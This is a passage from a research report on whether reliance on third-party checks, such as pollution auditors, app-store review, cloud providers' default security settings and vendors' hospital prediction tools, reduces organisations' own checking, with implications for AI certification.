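Checking less is sensible if the other party's check is reliable. The best evidence on what makes a check reliable comes from a randomised trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

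The trial covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year paid auditors more for accuracy. The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The new arrangement made auditors 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. Reporting also improved among audit firms that worked under both systems at once, so the improvement was not simply due to choosing better auditors.

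Because the trial introduced all four changes at once, it can't show which mattered most. The fall in pollution probably also depended on a regulator that could punish plants once it had accurate figures. Still, the trial shows that formal independence does little to make an outside auditor reliable if the company being audited can hire a different one.

AI providers generally choose and pay for their own certifiers, as hiring vendors do for bias audits. This arrangement is not evidence that any AI certificate is false. But a poor AI audit would be harder to expose than a poor pollution audit, because a pollution reading is easier to compare with the truth than a judgement about whether a company manages AI well. A deployer deciding how much to rely on a certificate could ask who picked the auditor and whether anyone repeats a sample of the tests.

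### Children's apps in 2018

Children's apps have a supply chain much like the lender's, with the developer in roughly the lender's position. SDK companies supply components, and the developer, often a very small one, builds them into an app and is responsible for the result. Google reviews the app before listing it on the Play Store. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires the developer to get verifiable parental consent before collecting many kinds of data from children under 13.

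*Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues, 2018) tested 5,855 free Android apps whose developers had promised Google that they complied with COPPA. A program tapped and swiped at random in each app for ten minutes while a modified phone recorded what data the app collected and where the data went. Random tapping can't count as a parent's consent, so any data that left the phone was sent without consent. The program reached fewer screens than a human tester, so the results are a minimum.

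About 57 per cent of the apps potentially violated COPPA. About 40 per cent sent personal data without standard encryption, 19 per cent sent identifiers to companies whose terms banned the use of their SDKs in children's apps, and about 5 per cent collected or shared location or contact details. These are potential violations because COPPA has exemptions that an outsider can't always assess.

Reyes and colleagues attribute most of the problem to SDKs, and suspect that developers often misunderstood them. Many SDKs had a setting that limited tracking in children's apps, but developers had to switch it on. Most of the 1,280 apps that included Facebook's code did not use its setting. Only 75 consistently sent Facebook a signal that the user was a child, while 342 sent a signal that the user was not a child and 836 sent no signal.

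COPPA also lets approved organisations certify apps. Reyes and colleagues found 237 certified apps, of which 10 per cent sent location or contact details without consent, about double the rate in the full sample. A third sent identifiers to companies that banned children's apps, compared with 19 per cent overall. Certification was therefore not a sign of a safer app, but it may not have caused the higher rates, because certified apps may come from larger companies that use more SDKs. Rates also varied widely between certifiers. Only one of the 66 apps certified by the Children's Advertising Review Unit sent location or contact details, compared with ten of the 24 certified by TRUSTe.

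### What developers thought Google had checked

In *Developers Say the Darnedest Things*, Alomar and Egelman (2022) asked developers of children's apps how they dealt with privacy law. They surveyed 50 organisations, ran a separate survey of 77 individuals, and interviewed 27 people at length. They also tested participants' apps to compare what developers believed with what their apps did.

Four-fifths of the organisations believed that all their apps complied with COPPA. Most were certain that their apps sent no data to other companies, but a quarter of those were wrong. Only 6 per cent of the organisations mentioned technical testing of SDKs, and 5 per cent of the individuals said they checked the settings by examining the data their apps sent. Developers whose apps leaked no personal data were not significantly more confident in their ability to handle privacy than developers whose apps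 leaked some.

Many developers relied on Google instead. Small developers in particular assumed that an app complied with the law if the store had accepted it. One said, "I am not liable because Google is checking". Most of the 27 interviewees had at least one SDK with the wrong privacy settings, and several had expected the store to reject the app if any settings were wrong. Google had sent warnings to 68 per cent of the individuals, but it did not check for all the faults that developers assumed it did.

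The SDK companies, meanwhile, expected the developer to handle privacy. *Developers Are Responsible* (Tahaei and Vaniea, 2021) found that the guidance of four popular advertising networks put responsibility for privacy decisions on the developer. The AI builders Widder and Nafus interviewed assumed that somebody further along the chain would check, while these app developers, who were further along the chain, assumed that somebody else already had.

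Both conditions that make crowding out harmful in the economic models held here. Developers misunderstood the store's review, and the loss of privacy fell on the children, so this is some of the best available evidence that false confidence exists among real companies.

Google's review may not have caused developers to check less. Many were tiny businesses that said they lacked the time and money for compliance, and they might have tested nothing even if the store had accepted every app without review. *Money makes the world go around* (Ekambaranathan, Zhao and Van Kleek, 2021) surveyed 134 developers of children's apps and interviewed 20, and found that they followed the rules of market leaders such as Google partly because they did not know of other guidelines. The store may even have increased developers' effort. Alomar and Egelman found that developers worried significantly more about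 removal from Google Play than about an investigation by regulators, which 68 per cent thought unlikely.

Larger companies often paid specialists such as PRIVO and kidSAFE, both COPPA certifiers, to review their apps. In the 2018 tests, seven of the 57 apps certified by PRIVO and four of the 42 certified by kidSAFE had sent location or contact details. Companies choose their own reviewers, as they do under Gujarat's ordinary system. These developers made a real effort, but its value depended on how good the reviews were, which Alomar and Egelman did not test.

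### After Google tightened its rules

Google changed its policies considerably after 2018. It banned children's apps from collecting the advertising ID, a code that lets companies track one device across many apps. It also limited these apps to advertising SDKs from an approved list, although SDK companies self-certify to get on it. Since July 2022, it has required every developer to publish a label stating what data the app collects.

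In *The Effect of Platform Policies on App Privacy Compliance* (2025), Alomar, Reardon and colleagues tested 7,377 children's apps between February and July 2023, using methods similar to those used in 2018.

| Share of children's apps | 2018 study | 2023 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the advertising ID | 59% | 8.8% |
| Sent the device's location | 3% | 0.1% |
| Sent an email address | 1.8% | One app |
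| Sent personal data without standard encryption | 40% | Under 1% |
| Used Unity's setting for children's apps correctly, among apps with Unity's SDK | 16.5% | 61% |

The 2018 study sampled only apps in Google's family programme, while the later one included others, but this difference can't explain much of the change. Among the apps in the 2023 tests that displayed the programme's badge, 10 per cent sent the advertising ID to a recipient other than Google's own app-measurement service, still far below 59 per cent.

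It is harder to tell how much of the improvement Google caused. There was no comparison group, and regulators had brought cases against app makers and SDK companies in the meantime. Some of the worst apps may have left the store, but existing apps also improved. Within a few months in 2023, 172 of the 828 apps that had sent personal data released versions that no longer sent some of it. Alomar and colleagues think Google's policies are the likely cause, which seems right because the largest falls closely match what Google banned.

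How developers configured their apps still mattered. Among the 741 apps that sent data to Unity, about 4 per cent of those with the correct setting for children also sent the advertising ID, compared with about 38 per cent of the rest. Another company, AdColony, offered several settings, but only one stopped the ID from leaving the phone, so an app with part of the configuration right could still send it. Of the 34 apps that sent AdColony the ID, 26 had correctly signalled that COPPA applied, but none had used the setting that blocked the ID. Another 109 apps did use it.

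The labels were much less successful. Of the 828 apps that sent personal data, 491 had a faulty label or none, including 109 labelled as collecting and sharing no data. The family badge was also a weak guide to which apps sent personal data. The published counts imply that about 10 per cent of apps with the badge did so, compared with 13 per cent of apps without it.

Alomar and colleagues then surveyed developers, and 53 of them replied in full. About three-quarters knew that SDKs had privacy settings, but only 55 per cent used them in any of their apps, and 64 per cent found them challenging. Some of those who left the settings alone said that Google had accepted their apps anyway, or that an SDK on Google's list needed no adjustment, though developers still have to configure those SDKs for children. Forty-five per cent trusted that the SDKs' data collection would not cause compliance problems,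 and 60 per cent had not used any tool to see what their apps sent before filling in the label. One developer said of the process, "Sometimes we know the answer, sometimes we choose at random", and described waiting for Google's decision and then correcting whatever was wrong.

Outcomes improved greatly, but developers' own checks remained patchy, and it is unclear whether developers checked more or less than before. In the later survey, at most 40 per cent of developers could have examined their apps' data, compared with 5 per cent in the earlier one, but the questions differed and only a small minority of developers replied to either survey. Still, there is no sign that developers checked less as Google did more.

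This pattern fits the distinction between general and local faults. A ban on sending the advertising ID applies equally to every children's app, so one company can enforce it for thousands of developers, careful or not. An accurate label depends on which SDKs an app contains and how its developer has set them, and the results for labels stayed poor. Google could take over more of this work too, by testing each app and drafting its label from the results. Just over half of the surveyed developers thought the store should prepare the labels automatically.

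### From individuals to organisations

Experiments on individuals are a fair guide to a one-person app studio, where the individual is the whole organisation. They are a weaker guide to a bank or a hospital, where the person who reads the certificate, the person who signs the contract and the person who could test the system may never meet.

This separation can make an organisation less careful than the people in it. In Alomar and Egelman's interviews, engineers at larger companies often left privacy to legal teams, and one worked at a firm with a single legal specialist for about 50 people. In the later survey, more than half of the companies gave the privacy label to non-technical staff, who would have difficulty finding out what the app sends. Tahaei and colleagues' participants chose the type of advertisement alone in a few minutes, but only 36 per cent had been at least moderately involved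 in choosing an advertising network at work.

Large companies also have resources that participants in online experiments lack. The few interviewees who considered what data an SDK collected before adopting it all worked for large companies. One of the developers checked that the app followed California's privacy law by using a network connection that made the phone appear to be in Los Angeles, and another removed tracking code from an SDK by hand. A large bank is probably more like these companies than like an experiment participant investing an imaginary inheritance.

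Organisations also check because their procedures require it, and what a procedure requires can change without anyone's beliefs changing. Suppose a hospital's purchasing form requires a local test of any AI product unless the vendor holds a recognised certificate. The hospital would then skip the test for a certified vendor's product even if its staff all doubted the certificate. Surveys of trust, including Tausch and colleagues', can't detect this kind of crowding out, but a researcher could find it by comparing purchasing forms and test records.

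## Cloud security when providers change the defaults

Cloud companies rent out storage, computing power and software over the internet. Several have taken over a security task that customers used to handle, either by changing a default or by making a protection compulsory from a known date. Researchers can compare outcomes before and after these dates, but the published figures are incomplete and most come from companies with a commercial interest in the results.

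### The shared responsibility model

Under the cloud industry's shared responsibility model, the cloud company secures the infrastructure and the customer secures what it puts there. As Oracle and KPMG's *Demystifying the Cloud Shared Responsibility Security Model* (2020) explains, the cloud company takes on more of the security duties as it runs more of the software. Its share would grow, for example, if a lender went from renting servers and installing everything itself to writing its own loan program on a managed platform, and grow again if the lender subscribed to finished loan software.

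| What needs securing | Rented servers | Managed platform | Finished application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, machines and physical network | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| The loan program itself | Customer | Customer | Provider |
| Security settings the customer can change | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Who can sign in, and what they can see | Customer | Customer | Customer |
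| The data | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The lender has the least to do when it uses a finished application, but it always has some responsibilities. For example, if an employee leaves and nobody closes their account, the lender is at fault in all three columns.

Some cloud companies warn customers about risky settings, such as storage open to the public, but the customer still has to act on the warning. A safer default applies without any action from the customer, who can still change it, whereas a compulsory rule removes that choice.

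### Whether customers know their share

Oracle and KPMG surveyed businesses on how well they understood the shared responsibility model. Nearly all respondents said they were familiar with the term, but only 8 per cent said they fully understood the model for every type of cloud service, down from 18 per cent in 2019. They found finished applications the most confusing, although customers have the least to do there. Oracle sells cloud services and KPMG sells advice, so both benefit if customers feel they need help. The fall may also mean that people had become more aware of what they didn't know.

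A survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates tested whether respondents knew who secures each of seven parts of a rented server account, the customer or the provider. Dark Reading's *On the Road to Good Cloud Security*, an article apparently from 2021 that names no sponsor, reports that 63 per cent wrongly assigned virtual network connections to the provider, 55 per cent applications and 50 per cent the people using them. Yet 94 per cent said their security team understood this division of responsibility well or very well.

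Forty-eight per cent of respondents also made the opposite mistake, thinking the customer had to secure the provider's physical data centre. Error rates of around half are roughly what guessing between two answers would produce, so the survey suggests general confusion more than the false confidence in providers that critics of absorption describe. Some respondents also had no direct responsibility for cloud security.

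### How vendors arrive at their breach statistics

Cloud and security companies often publish figures suggesting that customers cause nearly all breaches. Microsoft's *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (2022) reports that more than 99.9 per cent of hacked accounts lacked multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

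The share of hacked accounts that lacked MFA, 99.9 per cent, can't show how much MFA helps unless we also know what share of all accounts lacked it. If 90 per cent of all accounts lacked MFA, an account without it was about 111 times as likely to be hacked as an account with it. If 99 per cent lacked it, the ratio was about 10, and if 99.9 per cent lacked it, the two groups were equally likely to be hacked. MFA surely does help, since a stolen password is no longer enough on its own.

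Figures about fault also depend on how the industry divides responsibility between providers and customers. If a thief enters the lender's account with a stolen password, the breach counts against the lender, because sign-in is the customer's job. If the provider had made MFA compulsory and the thief still got in with a password alone, the same breach would count against the provider.

Customers also have many security tasks to get wrong. Smith (2020), in *The 'Shared Responsibility' Misnomer*, writes that people take "shared" to mean split equally, whereas almost every cloud product has its own security settings, which customers must learn, apply and recheck. A company using five cloud platforms must do this for each one. Smith worked for a firm that investigates breaches, and so had an interest in stressing the difficulty, but a party with most of the tasks will still tend to have most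 of the failures, even if it is no more careless than the other.

### Closing storage to the public

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, stores customers' files in containers called buckets. Buckets have always been private by default, but several overlapping settings control access, so customers can open one to the internet by mistake. In 2018 AWS introduced a block that keeps a bucket closed even if another setting would open it. AWS's *Heads-Up* announced that every new bucket would have the block from April 2023. Buckets created through the AWS website already had it by default, so the change mainly affected buckets that customers' programs create. Customers who want a public bucket can still remove the block.

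Datadog, which sells monitoring software, examines its customers' cloud settings every autumn. The table combines its *State of AWS Security* (2022) and its *State of Cloud Security* reports from 2023 and 2024. The table also covers Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which blocks public access by default in storage accounts created after November 2023.

| Autumn | AWS buckets with the block | AWS buckets open to the public | Azure containers open to the public |
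|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 52% | 2% (broader definition) | Not measured |
| 2023 | 72% | 1.5% | 5% |
| 2024 | 79% | 1.48% | 2.6% |

The block spread quickly at AWS, but the share of public buckets fell only from 2 to 1.5 per cent. Even that fall may not be real, because Datadog narrowed its definition of a public bucket after 2022.

One reason is that the new default did not apply to existing buckets, according to *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025), which also reports that use of the block was levelling off. Many public buckets are also public on purpose, for instance to hold a website's images. The security company Tenable found sensitive data in nearly one in ten of the public buckets it scanned in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The share of public buckets is therefore a poor measure of harm, and would stay well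 above zero even if customers stopped making mistakes.

It also misses some dangerous buckets. *Stratosphere* (2023), an academic study of cloud storage, found 636 AWS buckets that were nominally private but let any stranger change their permissions. They made up 5 per cent of the private buckets whose permissions the researchers could read. AWS's 2023 change should prevent this in new buckets, because it also switched off the older permission lists that allowed it.

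Datadog credits Microsoft's new default for the fall in the share of Azure containers that were public, from 5 to 2.6 per cent, but the default is unlikely to explain all of it. If 5 per cent of the older containers had stayed public and every new one was closed, new containers would have to make up 48 per cent of the total to produce that fall. Only 42 per cent of containers were in accounts that blocked public access, and some of those accounts must have been older ones whose owners had chosen the block. Datadog also drew its 2024 sample from users of more of its products, so the two figures describe different groups of companies.

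### What happens without a default

AWS left customers to enforce a different protection themselves. Programs on a rented server can get temporary credentials from an internal AWS service, and attackers sometimes trick a program into fetching these credentials for them. In 2019 AWS released a second version of the service that makes this attack much harder, but customers had to require it on each server.

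Three years later, Datadog found that only 7 per cent of servers required the safer version. The share rose to 21 per cent in 2023 and 32 per cent in 2024, after AWS made the safer version the default for a popular server set-up and offered customers a setting that covers all new servers in a region. In 2024, 42 per cent of servers launched in the previous two weeks required it, compared with 10 per cent of those more than a year old.

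Requiring the safer version would have caused most customers no trouble, since 70 per cent of servers had used only that version for the previous two weeks. Yet most customers had not turned the requirement on. A provider that takes over a task like this displaces very little customer effort.

### Microsoft's sign-in protection

Microsoft introduced security defaults, a package of sign-in protections that includes multi-factor authentication (MFA), for new organisations in October 2019. Microsoft explained that many customers just want to set up email and "won't configure security settings until they've been hacked". In May 2022 it began switching the package on for existing customers who had neither adopted it nor set up sign-in rules of their own.

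By then the package covered more than 30 million organisations, and according to Microsoft they experienced 80 per cent less compromise than its customers overall. This figure compares different organisations, not the same ones before and after they got the package. Most of those with the package had joined since 2019, so they probably had fewer forgotten accounts and old passwords. They may also have been smaller, with fewer accounts to attack. On the other hand, the overall figure includes the protected organisations, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. It would be far more informative to compare compromise rates for the existing customers in the months before and after Microsoft switched the package on.

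Customers rarely undo a change to the defaults. Microsoft reports that it enabled security defaults for 20 million customers using its free service and that 94 per cent kept them. Presumably some of them approved of the change and others never noticed it.

Larger organisations can replace Microsoft's defaults with their own rules, which can leave gaps. In October 2023, four years after Microsoft introduced the defaults, Datadog found that only 20 per cent of the Azure organisations in its sample had every user sign in with MFA. Microsoft has since made MFA mandatory for all Azure users.

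### Snowflake after the 2024 thefts

Snowflake runs a cloud service that stores and analyses companies' data. In 2024, hackers used stolen passwords to enter the accounts of about 165 of its customers, then tried to extort money from many of them. Krebs (2026), in *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions*, names Ticketmaster and the loan marketplace LendingTree among the targets and reports that one of the hackers pleaded guilty in August 2026.

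SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* summarises an investigation by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, into attacks on Snowflake customers. Malware had stolen the customers' passwords from computers outside Snowflake, in some cases as early as 2020. The customers had not turned on multi-factor authentication, changed the exposed passwords or limited the network locations from which people could sign in. Mandiant traced every incident it handled to a customer's stolen credentials and found no evidence of a break-in to Snowflake's own systems.

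Under the shared responsibility model, the thefts were therefore the customers' fault. But Snowflake could have blocked password-only logins across its whole service, and it knew the value of doing so, since it used MFA for its own corporate and production systems. An attacker also got into a former Snowflake employee's demonstration account, which did not have MFA but held no sensitive data.

Snowflake then took over the decision in stages. The last three dates in the table come from Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* and were plans when Snowflake published them.

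| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Customers' administrators can require MFA for everyone in their account |
| October 2024 | MFA becomes the default for people in newly created accounts |
| September 2025 to January 2026 | MFA becomes compulsory for people who use a password on Snowflake's own website |
| May to July 2026 | The rule extends to all new users, whatever tool they use |
| August to October 2026 | The rule extends to all existing users, and programs can no longer sign in with passwords |

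Trial accounts are exempt, as are reader accounts, which customers use to share data with outsiders. The rule suits nearly everyone, but it took more than two years to introduce. In December 2024 Snowflake promised to end password-only sign-in by November 2025, but it later moved the deadline for this final stage to August 2026 and then to October 2026, after customers complained that the timetable was too complicated. Customers also had to change how automated programs sign in, because a program that fetches data every night can't type in a code from a phone.

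Outsiders can't measure how much Snowflake's ban on password-only sign-in has helped, because they have no baseline. When Snowflake announced the ban in December 2024, it declined to tell Cybersecurity Dive how many customers used MFA or how many still signed in with only a password. The ban should work against the method used in 2024, because a password stolen in 2020 no longer opens an account by itself. But thefts may not have fallen overall, since attackers can change their methods.

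On 6 October 2026, customers of the fashion retailer ASOS received a message through its app in which hackers claimed to have "fully compromised" its Snowflake account. Poireault (2026), in *ASOS Customers Sent “Hacked” Message Amid Suspected Snowflake Breach*, reported that ASOS had not confirmed a break-in. One security researcher noted that ASOS uses marketing software that runs on Snowflake, so the connection could be indirect. Until someone establishes whether and how the hackers got in, the incident is not evidence that the new rule failed.

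### Whether customers relaxed elsewhere

Customers might neglect other protections if these changes made them complacent. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) tracks several security practices that customers still handle themselves. Some involve access keys, codes that let a program or person into a cloud account and keep working until someone cancels them.

| Share of customers or users | Earlier | 2026 | Direction |
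|---|---|---|---|
| AWS customers whose staff sign in only through a central system | 55% (2024) | 63% | Safer |
| AWS customers that limit access to trusted accounts or networks | 40% (2025) | 55% | Safer |
| AWS customers that run servers in their most powerful account | 9% (2025) | 14% | Riskier |
| AWS users with access keys over three years old | 20% (2023) | 30% | Riskier |
| Google Cloud service accounts with keys over three years old | About 17% (2023) | 29% | Riskier |
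| Azure applications with keys over three years old | About 17% (2024) | About 13% | Safer |

There is no general decline in customers' care. Old keys became more common at AWS after it closed new buckets by default, but they also became more common at Google. If safer defaults made customers careless about keys, we would expect to see it at Azure, where Microsoft had changed the defaults for both storage and sign-in, but old keys became rarer there.

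This is still a weak test. Datadog's customers pay for monitoring and are probably more careful than most. There is no comparison group of similar companies that kept the old defaults. Datadog also began counting some newer kinds of access limit in 2026, which may account for part of the rise from 40 to 55 per cent. A small amount of crowding out could easily occur without showing up in these trends.

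### Relying on the provider's audit

A lender that stores loan applications on AWS may have to prove to its auditor that the data are secure. The lender can't inspect AWS's data centers, so its auditor relies on a report by an auditor that AWS hired. Protections that a customer's auditor accepts based on the provider's report are called inherited controls.

Inheriting the provider's controls saves much duplicated work, but only for the parts of security the provider is responsible for. Oracle and KPMG stress that the provider's compliance programme does not cover how customers configure services, who they give access to or what data they store. Audit reports on cloud companies therefore commonly list controls that the customer must run for the provider's controls to be effective. Typical examples are closing the accounts of people who leave and regularly reviewing who has access.

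Snowflake's security page lists many certificates and audit reports, including ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. All of them could be accurate even if a customer's staff still sign in with passwords that were stolen years earlier.

Datadog's figures give some idea of how often customers neglect their share. In 2023, 45 per cent of its AWS customers had at least one user who signed in to the AWS control panel without MFA. In 2024, more than a quarter of customers' systems for running applications on one managed AWS service kept no audit logs, which a company needs to reconstruct what an intruder did. These logs are off by default.

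Datadog did not compare these settings with what the companies had told their auditors, so its figures don't measure how often an audit missed a neglected control. An audit could miss one even if nobody held a false belief. If the lender's auditor files the AWS report without going through the report's list of customer controls, those controls go untested because of the procedure, much as a hospital could skip a local test because of its purchasing form.

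### From storage settings to AI models

Cloud companies have extended the shared responsibility model to AI. Microsoft's version separates the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and its use. Customers keep some responsibility for use even when they buy a finished assistant. As with storage, the provider supplies protective defaults, such as Azure's content filters.

The comparison works well for ordinary security tasks around a model, including when the provider's default is the less safe option. When a customer sets up an AI service on Azure, Microsoft automatically creates long-lasting access keys, and Datadog found in 2026 that 97 per cent of organisations using the service left this unchanged. On Amazon's equivalent, Bedrock, 17 per cent of organisations used such keys. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first counts organisations with keys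 available and the second counts those that use them. Criminals steal such keys to resell access to models. Changing the default would protect nearly all of Azure's AI customers, including those that never look at their settings.

The comparison with cloud security is weaker for a model's outputs. AWS could block public access to every new bucket by default because, as it explained, most applications don't need public buckets. No single filter setting suits most applications, as the medical tests showed. A provider can offer several settings, but someone who knows how the model will be used has to choose among them.

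Mistakes are also easier to notice in cloud storage than in a chatbot. If AWS's block stops a customer from making a bucket public when it should be, the customer gets an error message and can remove the block in minutes. An investigator can check whether a bucket is public by reading its settings. A chatbot that gives an applicant the wrong interest rate produces no error message, and nothing in its settings would reveal the problem. To find it, the lender has to ask the chatbot questions and compare the answers with the lender's rate table.

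## Hospitals that use vendors' prediction tools

A hospital can check a prediction more easily than a lender can check its chatbot, because the hospital usually finds out what happened to the patient. If a tool flags 100 patients as likely to return within a month, the hospital's records will later show how many did. Researchers who test language models in medicine often have to write the questions and judge the answers, whereas a hospital can test a prediction tool against real patients' outcomes.

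Most American hospitals that use prediction tools get at least some of them from the company that supplies their electronic health record, the software that holds patients' notes, test results and prescriptions. About half also buy models from other companies, and about half build some of their own. Epic, the largest supplier of health record software, includes several models in its product, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When a hospital uses these models, Epic is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

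### How many American hospitals test

In January 2025 Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues published an analysis of 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025), the university's own account, reports that 65 per cent of the hospitals used prediction models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61 per cent had tested the models for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias, such as more false alarms for patients of one race than another.

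Eight months later ONC, the US health department's office for health information technology, published much higher figures in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*. In 2024, 82 per cent of hospitals with prediction models had tested for accuracy and 74 per cent for bias. Most of the apparent 30-point rise in bias testing in a year between the two reports comes from a difference in counting, as ONC's figures for both years show.

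| Share of hospitals with prediction models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at least one model for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least one model for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

Nong's team used the same 2023 survey, and its figures of 61 and 44 per cent are almost identical to ONC's 2023 figures for hospitals that tested all or most of their models. The team almost certainly counted only those hospitals, while ONC's headline figures include any hospital that tested at least one model. The share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models rose by 8 percentage points for accuracy and 13 for bias. The share that tested any models hardly rose, but the hospitals that did test covered more of their models.

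These survey answers are a generous measure of local testing. The question was what share of a hospital's models had been "evaluated using data from your hospital or health system", so a test at one hospital in a large chain could count for all the others, even if their patients differ. The question did not cover how many patients the test included, what the results were or whether anyone changed anything afterwards. About half of the hospitals replied in 2024, and ONC weighted the answers to account for those that did not.

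The respondent was typically the hospital's chief information officer, yet 15 per cent didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21 per cent didn't know whether anyone had tested them for bias. ONC seems to have kept these answers in its totals. If so, only about 3 per cent of hospitals said that they had tested no model for accuracy, and about 5 per cent said the same for bias, which means that most hospitals that didn't report testing didn't know whether it had been done. Three-quarters of hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four, so each body could easily assume that another had done the evaluation.

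### Which hospitals test more

Fierce Healthcare reported in *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* that, in Nong's analysis, local testing was more common at hospitals that had built their own models than at those using an algorithm from their records vendor. This difference may not mean that vendors' work crowds out hospitals' own checks, because size and money affect both building and testing. A hospital that can build a model already employs people who could test one, and hospitals with higher profit margins or in multi-hospital systems also tested more.

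According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong's team suggested that a hospital might not test thoroughly because of cost, underestimating the potential harm, a lack of technical capacity, no financial incentive, or a belief that nobody requires it. These reasons don't include trust in the vendor, though it could well lead a hospital to underestimate the harm.

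However, ONC's figures show that a larger share of the market-leading records vendor's customers tested models than of other vendors' customers. The table gives the share of hospitals in each group that tested. ONC does not label these as figures for all or most models, but their average matches that measure, not the higher one.

| Hospitals with prediction models | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
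|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of the leading vendor | 69% | 80% | 45% | 64% |
| Customers of other vendors | 53% | 52% | 42% | 45% |
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% | 74% | 45% | 61% |
| Under 100 beds | 61% | 65% | 41% | 52% |

ONC does not name the leading vendor, but it is presumably Epic, which had 42 per cent of the US acute care market in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Among hospitals with prediction models in 2024, 90 per cent of the leading vendor's customers used some that their vendor had developed, compared with 59 per cent of other vendors' customers. If a vendor's work simply replaced the hospital's, the leading vendor's customers should test least.

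Hospital size explains little of the gap between vendors, since the largest and smallest hospitals were only 9 points apart on either kind of test in 2024. Belonging to a hospital system matters much more, with members 35 points ahead of independent hospitals on testing for accuracy. If independent hospitals mostly buy from smaller vendors, that difference alone would create a gap between vendors.

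A rough calculation from ONC's figures suggests that system membership could explain at most half of the 28-point gap in accuracy testing between the leading vendor's customers and those of the smaller vendors. About 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used prediction models, as did about 440 customers of the smaller vendors. If all 170 were among those 440, and testing depended only on system membership, 76 per cent of the leading vendor's customers would test for accuracy, compared with about 62 per cent of the others, a gap of 14 points. Money and skilled staff could account for some of the remainder.

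Building models in-house doesn't explain the difference in testing well either. The leading vendor's customers tested more than other hospitals in both 2023 and 2024, but they were less likely to build some of their own models in 2023 (50 against 59 per cent) and more likely to in 2024 (56 against 38 per cent).

Another possibility is that the leading vendor makes testing easier. Epic told TechTarget that its current sepsis model has built-in features for adapting it to a particular site, and that it advises customers to validate models locally. The vendor would then be helping hospitals do their own checks rather than doing the checks for them. Testing by the leading vendor's customers rose sharply between 2023 and 2024 while testing by other vendors' customers barely changed, which is consistent with this explanation. But testing rose by similar amounts across all hospitals in systems,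 so the cause could equally be that large hospital groups were setting up AI committees. The survey did not ask whether hospitals had used a vendor's tools for their tests. If many do, what they check depends partly on which measures the vendor builds in.

For-profit hospitals' answers are a reason to be cautious about all of these percentages. These hospitals reported the most testing of any group, at 83 per cent for both accuracy and bias in 2024, although only a quarter of them used their records vendor's models. Their figures for accuracy and bias were also identical in 2023, at 85 per cent, and the share building their own models fell from 83 to 43 per cent in a year. The most likely reason is that a few chains gave the same answers for many hospitals, so the figures for these 222 hospitals may reflect only a handful of decisions at head offices.

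### Two safety cases for every tool in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) has one safety standard for the manufacturer of health software and another for the organisation that deploys it, so researchers can count the two parties' work separately. Under the manufacturer's standard, DCB0129, the company identifies the product's clinical risks, reduces them and records the evidence in a safety case. Under DCB0160, the deploying organisation does the same for its own setting. The manufacturer writes one safety case for all its customers, but each customer has to write its own.

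For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, mostly the trusts that run hospitals and other services. Of these, 178 reported 14,747 deployments in total, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. The count covers all kinds of clinical software, not just AI. Some organisations could not say which tools had safety cases, so each percentage below is based on between about 8,500 and 9,300 deployments. The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because their bases differ.

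| Safety cases on file | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Both | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| Deployer's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

Thirteen organisations held both the manufacturer's case and their own for every tool they used. Another 12 held the manufacturer's case for every tool, and three held their own for every tool, but these 15 apparently lacked a full set of the other document.

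This neglect is widespread, but it doesn't look much like crowding out. If manufacturers' safety work made trusts complacent, many deployments should have the manufacturer's safety case but not the trust's, yet under 9 per cent do. The published shares also imply that trusts had written their own safety case for about two-thirds of the deployments where they held the manufacturer's, compared with only about 6 per cent of those where they did not.

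That association is far too strong to be due to chance, but it doesn't prove that manufacturers' work encourages trusts to do their own. A well-organised trust will both ask for the manufacturer's document and write its own, and the manufacturer's list of risks gives a trust something to start from. Either explanation would produce the same pattern, even if some trusts checked a little less carefully after seeing the manufacturer's document.

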